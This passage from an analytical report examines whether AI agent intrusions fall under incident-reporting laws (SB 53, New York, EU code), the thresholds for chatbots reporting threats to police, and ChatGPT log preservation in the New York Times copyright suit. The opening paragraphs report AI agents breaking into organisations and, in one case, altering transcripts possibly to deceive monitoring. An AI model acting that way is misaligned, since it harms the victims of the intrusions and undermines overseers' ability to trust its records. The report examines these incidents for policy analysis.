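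The intrusions probably weren't critical safety incidents under SB 53. They caused no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face case comes closest, because the agents altered parts of some transcripts. If they did this to deceive OpenAI's monitoring, the fourth category might apply. The agents were being tested, but the test presumably wasn't designed to elicit tampering with records. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the tampering showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, so the argument for applying the fourth category is weaker in its case.

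New York's rules take effect in 2027 and are narrower than the bill that legislators passed in June 2025. That bill covered a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if its behavior was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. An agent that attacks the wrong company fits that description fairly well. The amended act largely adopted California's definition, so New York probably won't receive a report of such an attack, even though its reporting deadline is shorter than California's.

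An intrusion that injures nobody can therefore fall outside all four sets of rules if the model responsible is unreleased. Data protection law may cover some of these intrusions. If Claude downloaded personal data from a company subject to the EU's GDPR, that company would normally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its data protection authority. But at least two of the organisations Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusion, and a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

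Another gap is that the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic discovered the January intrusion in August, so a report sent five days later would have been on time under the code, even though the intrusion happened about seven months earlier. A company that never searches its transcripts may never discover an incident, and so may never have to report one. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, but it doesn't say how much of their own traffic they must search.

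No report on the July incidents, under either SB 53 or the EU rules, appears to be public. This is weak evidence about whether the companies filed any. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and the first official summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information.

### How low to set the threshold for calling the police

The simplest argument for a lower reporting threshold comes from British Columbia's lawsuit, which says, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the province's premier, David Eby, wants one national threshold for all AI companies. Without one, whether the police learn of a threat depends on which chatbot the person used.

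A call to the police might not have prevented this attack. OpenAI knew only what the attacker had typed. Diab, a law professor who opposes mandatory reporting, points out that the police already knew her. They had visited her home on several mental-health calls and had seized guns there, which the lawful owner later got back. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily more than once.

Diab concludes that AI companies lack the context to judge threats. This is a good reason not to let a company decide alone that someone is dangerous, but it does little to justify the company keeping quiet. OpenAI had the conversations and the police had the context, so nobody could consider them together.

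The better argument against a low threshold is that companies would report many harmless people to the police. Users ask chatbots for crime novels and violent role-play, and they also vent. As an invented example, suppose that 20 users a year discuss a killing they intend to carry out. The company refers 500 people to the police under a strict threshold, including eight of the 20, and 10,000 under a looser one, including 15 of the 20. By loosening the threshold, it reports seven more dangerous people but makes 9,493 more false reports, or about 1,356 for each additional dangerous person.

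If the police spent five hours on each extra report, they would need about 6,800 hours, or nearly four officers working for a year, for every additional dangerous person they found. Many people would accept that much police work for a chance to prevent a murder. But an unexpected police visit can also do harm. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI gave the risk of such harm to a young person as a reason for not reporting.

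Users may also stop confiding in chatbots for fear of the police. Suppose half of the 20 people in the invented example kept their plans to themselves for this reason. The looser threshold, which caught three quarters of those who talked, would then find seven or eight people, no more than the strict one did. Others who stopped talking would never have hurt anyone, and some might have called a helpline on a chatbot's advice. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but it would probably depend on whether users hear about thousands of mistaken visits or a few justified ones.

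Another objection is that mandatory reporting could increase surveillance. When the Canadian government proposed in 2021 that platforms monitor users and report quickly to the police, critics warned of over-reporting and wider surveillance of lawful speech (Geist, 2026). The objection is strongest against a law that makes companies scan conversations they would otherwise leave alone. It is weaker against a duty to act on what they have already found, since OpenAI scanned the attacker's conversations without any law requiring it. But a company that faced penalties for missing a threat would have a reason to scan more.

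One compromise is to send reports to an independent body of threat-assessment specialists, which would pass only the serious ones to the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to an agency that works this way. Diab objects that the specialists would still be judging fragments of conversation. But the specialists could be given some of the missing context, such as earlier police calls, which few people would want OpenAI to have.

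A narrower duty could apply only when a trained reviewer reads the conversation and concludes that the threat is credible. A manager who disagreed would have to record their reasons or let the report go ahead. This would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report every automated flag, and if the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, it would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. However, the duty could also make reviewers reluctant to call a threat credible. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants a reporting rule to be considered but told The Canadian Press that "it's really hard to write this appropriately".

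Bill C-34 would leave that choice to its five-year review, but the figures it requires companies to publish may not give reviewers enough information to decide. A company that received 500 recommendations to call the police and rejected 490 would publish the same count as one that received ten and accepted them all. To find out whether the threshold was too high, the reviewers would also need the rejected recommendations and some way of checking which of the users named in them later hurt someone.

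## ChatGPT logs as evidence in copyright litigation

Courts can also demand the chats of users who aren't suspected of wrongdoing. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other news publishers brought similar cases, which a federal court in New York is handling together. The publishers wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to show that it reproduces their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of these records, as it had promised its users.

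### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had told it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

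OpenAI objected that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it already had, and that keeping them was difficult and overrode its users' choices. Three days later, Wang (2025) declined in a second *Order* to change her decision. She had earlier imagined a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such users delete more chats than others do, the remaining chats understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

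The inference is reasonable, but its importance depends on how many chats users delete. Suppose copying is ten times as common in deleted chats as in the rest. Deleted chats would then contain about 9 percent of the copying if users delete 1 percent of their chats, and about 71 percent if they delete 20 percent. The actual share of chats deleted is blacked out in the public version of a later motion by the publishers.

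OpenAI kept the segregated chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. According to OpenAI's posts and the law firm Anderson Kill, the order covered different users from those in the sample of 20 million chats that the publishers later obtained.

| | Preservation order | Sample of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team; API customers without zero data retention | Consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 |
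| **Exempt** | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu; API customers with zero data retention | Enterprise, Edu, Business (formerly Team) and API customers; temporary and deleted chats |
| **European users** | Covered at first, dropped in October 2025 | OpenAI mentions no exemption |

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York made this official on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), after the two sides had agreed terms. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already segregated, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the user is. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York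 Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the remaining store as limited data from April to September 2025.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They needed a large sample because copying is rare. Their expert estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of chats were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million but only one to six in 100,000.

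The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant chats. In its December appeal, OpenAI (2025) proposed searching for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles and handing over only the chats that contained them. It would use classifiers to describe how people used ChatGPT in the rest. OpenAI argued that those other chats contained details of strangers' finances, immigration problems and trading strategies, and that these people had no chance to object. It also pointed out that the court had so far let the Times withhold its own staff's chats.

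In a letter to the court, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider on 3 December. She found that chats without any news text were relevant too, because OpenAI's defence of fair use (which allows some copying without permission) relied partly on ChatGPT's many other uses. This finding is a good answer to OpenAI's proposal, because publishers who received only classifier labels for those chats would have had to trust OpenAI's classifiers on a point that OpenAI wanted to prove.

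Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three privacy safeguards that Wang relied on: the number of chats was cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the data. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure.

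### 19 billion redactions

OpenAI's de-identification procedure was meant to remove names, contact details, identifying numbers and passwords, but not private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as a diagnosis or confidential code. OpenAI argued that this limitation was a reason not to produce the chats at all.

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, or about 1,230 redactions per log, and told OpenAI that the data was "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that this version still hid some of their names and web domains, which they needed to search for.

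They also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats they had selected because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The dates of the deletions matter because deleting a selected chat in early September 2025 would have broken the preservation order, while deleting it in October might have broken only the general duty to preserve evidence. Wang said in February 2026 that it was still an open issue whether OpenAI had complied with her order.

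The parties also disagree about how hard the logs were to search. OpenAI says it compresses old chats for long-term storage and must decompress them to search anything beyond a little metadata, such as the date. In May 2025, one of its employees swore that it had no way to search a large set of chats for particular content, and that building one would be costly. The publishers reply that OpenAI kept recent chats in searchable tables for 30 days, and that it already had a de-identified set of 78 million chats and tools for finding copied text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to block such copying.

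On 9 July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats and telling the jury that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying. OpenAI answered on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Much of the testimony the publishers rely on is blacked out in public, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI misled the court, though they can more easily verify the judge's complaint about the redactions.

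OpenAI's page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, updated after 30 October, lists no ruling on the request for sanctions, though it mostly lists developments that favour OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the main question, whether the copying was fair use, was also undecided on 2 November.

### How the GDPR limits logs

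Wang's order applied even to chats that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. In the EU, the main such law is the GDPR, and four of its rules matter most for logs:

- Purpose limitation means that a company has to collect personal data for stated purposes and can't reuse it for incompatible ones. If the hiring firm logs recruiters' activity to catch attacks, it can't simply use the log to rank them by speed.
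- Data minimisation means that it may collect only what those purposes require. It may need the score of every CV but the text of only a few.
- Storage limitation means that it can't keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require.
- The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted in some circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs it.

None of this forbids logging, and the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. Firms can also refuse some erasure requests, because the right to erasure has an exception for records that EU or national law requires. Suppose a candidate's CV was blocked, and two months later they ask the hiring firm to delete everything about it. Once the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies, the firm can keep the log entry. It would find it harder to justify keeping the full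 CV if the entry was adequate without it.

Another exception covers data that a firm needs for legal claims. If the candidate has threatened to sue, the firm has a strong reason to keep the CV. The possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every CV forever, though the firm could defend a retention period based on the time limit for discrimination claims.

### What a foreign court order can justify

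Under the GDPR, a company can use a legal obligation as its basis for processing data only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law, which includes the AI Act but not an American court order. Article 48 makes a foreign judgment requiring a company to transfer or disclose personal data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the company may have other grounds for the transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, completed guidance on Article 48 in June 2025. The guidance mainly concerns requests from foreign authorities, but its two steps are also useful here: the company needs a legal basis for processing the data and a separate ground for sending it abroad.

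OpenAI could have argued that it had a legitimate interest in obeying a court that could punish it, and that it needed the chats for a legal claim. Both arguments require that keeping the data was necessary, which would be fairly easy to argue for accounts linked to the publishers' list of domains, but much harder for every chat that Europeans deleted over several months. OpenAI told users who asked about the GDPR that it was complying "because we must follow the law", which does little to resolve a conflict between two laws.

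The October agreement removed most of the conflict by exempting the European data. But the parties negotiated that exemption, so it isn't a ruling that the GDPR overrides an American order.

### Keeping less, and what it costs an investigator

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. This is good advice until a company expects to be sued, but after that it can't start deleting relevant logs and call that data minimisation. Companies usually try to reduce the risk in four ways, each of which makes the log less useful as evidence.

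| Method | What an investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing prompts | Check whether two prompts were identical | What the user asked, and any near-copies |
| Redaction | Read the rest of the chat | Searches for whatever the company removed |
| Pseudonyms | Follow one account across many chats | The person's identity, without the separate list of names |
| Separate stores with different deletion dates | Count old events from the metadata | The text, once its earlier deletion date has passed |

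Hashes would have been almost useless to the publishers, who were also looking for answers that copied only part of an article. Hashing also protects short texts poorly. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but an investigator then needs the key holder's help to check a prompt.

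Redaction does less damage to the evidence if the company searches the logs first. OpenAI could have marked every chat containing a publisher's web address, then removed personal details but kept the web addresses. It could also replace each name with a consistent label, such as "person 1", so readers can still tell people apart.

Pseudonyms are useful because they connect one person's chats, but those connections can reveal who the person is. In 2006, AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidance of January 2025 treats pseudonymised data as personal data if someone could use additional information to link it to a person. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify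 the person. The hiring firm, which holds the list of names, would therefore still have to treat its log as personal data, even if an outside auditor with a copy might not.

With separate stores, the hiring firm could delete the text of harmless CVs after 30 days and keep scores and version numbers for a year. If a candidate sued on day 20, the firm would have to keep the relevant text, so it needs a way to find it. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the chats that mentioned the publishers' content. The publishers say this was false. But if a company can't pick out the relevant chats, a judge who wants to protect the evidence has little choice but to order it to keep all its chats.
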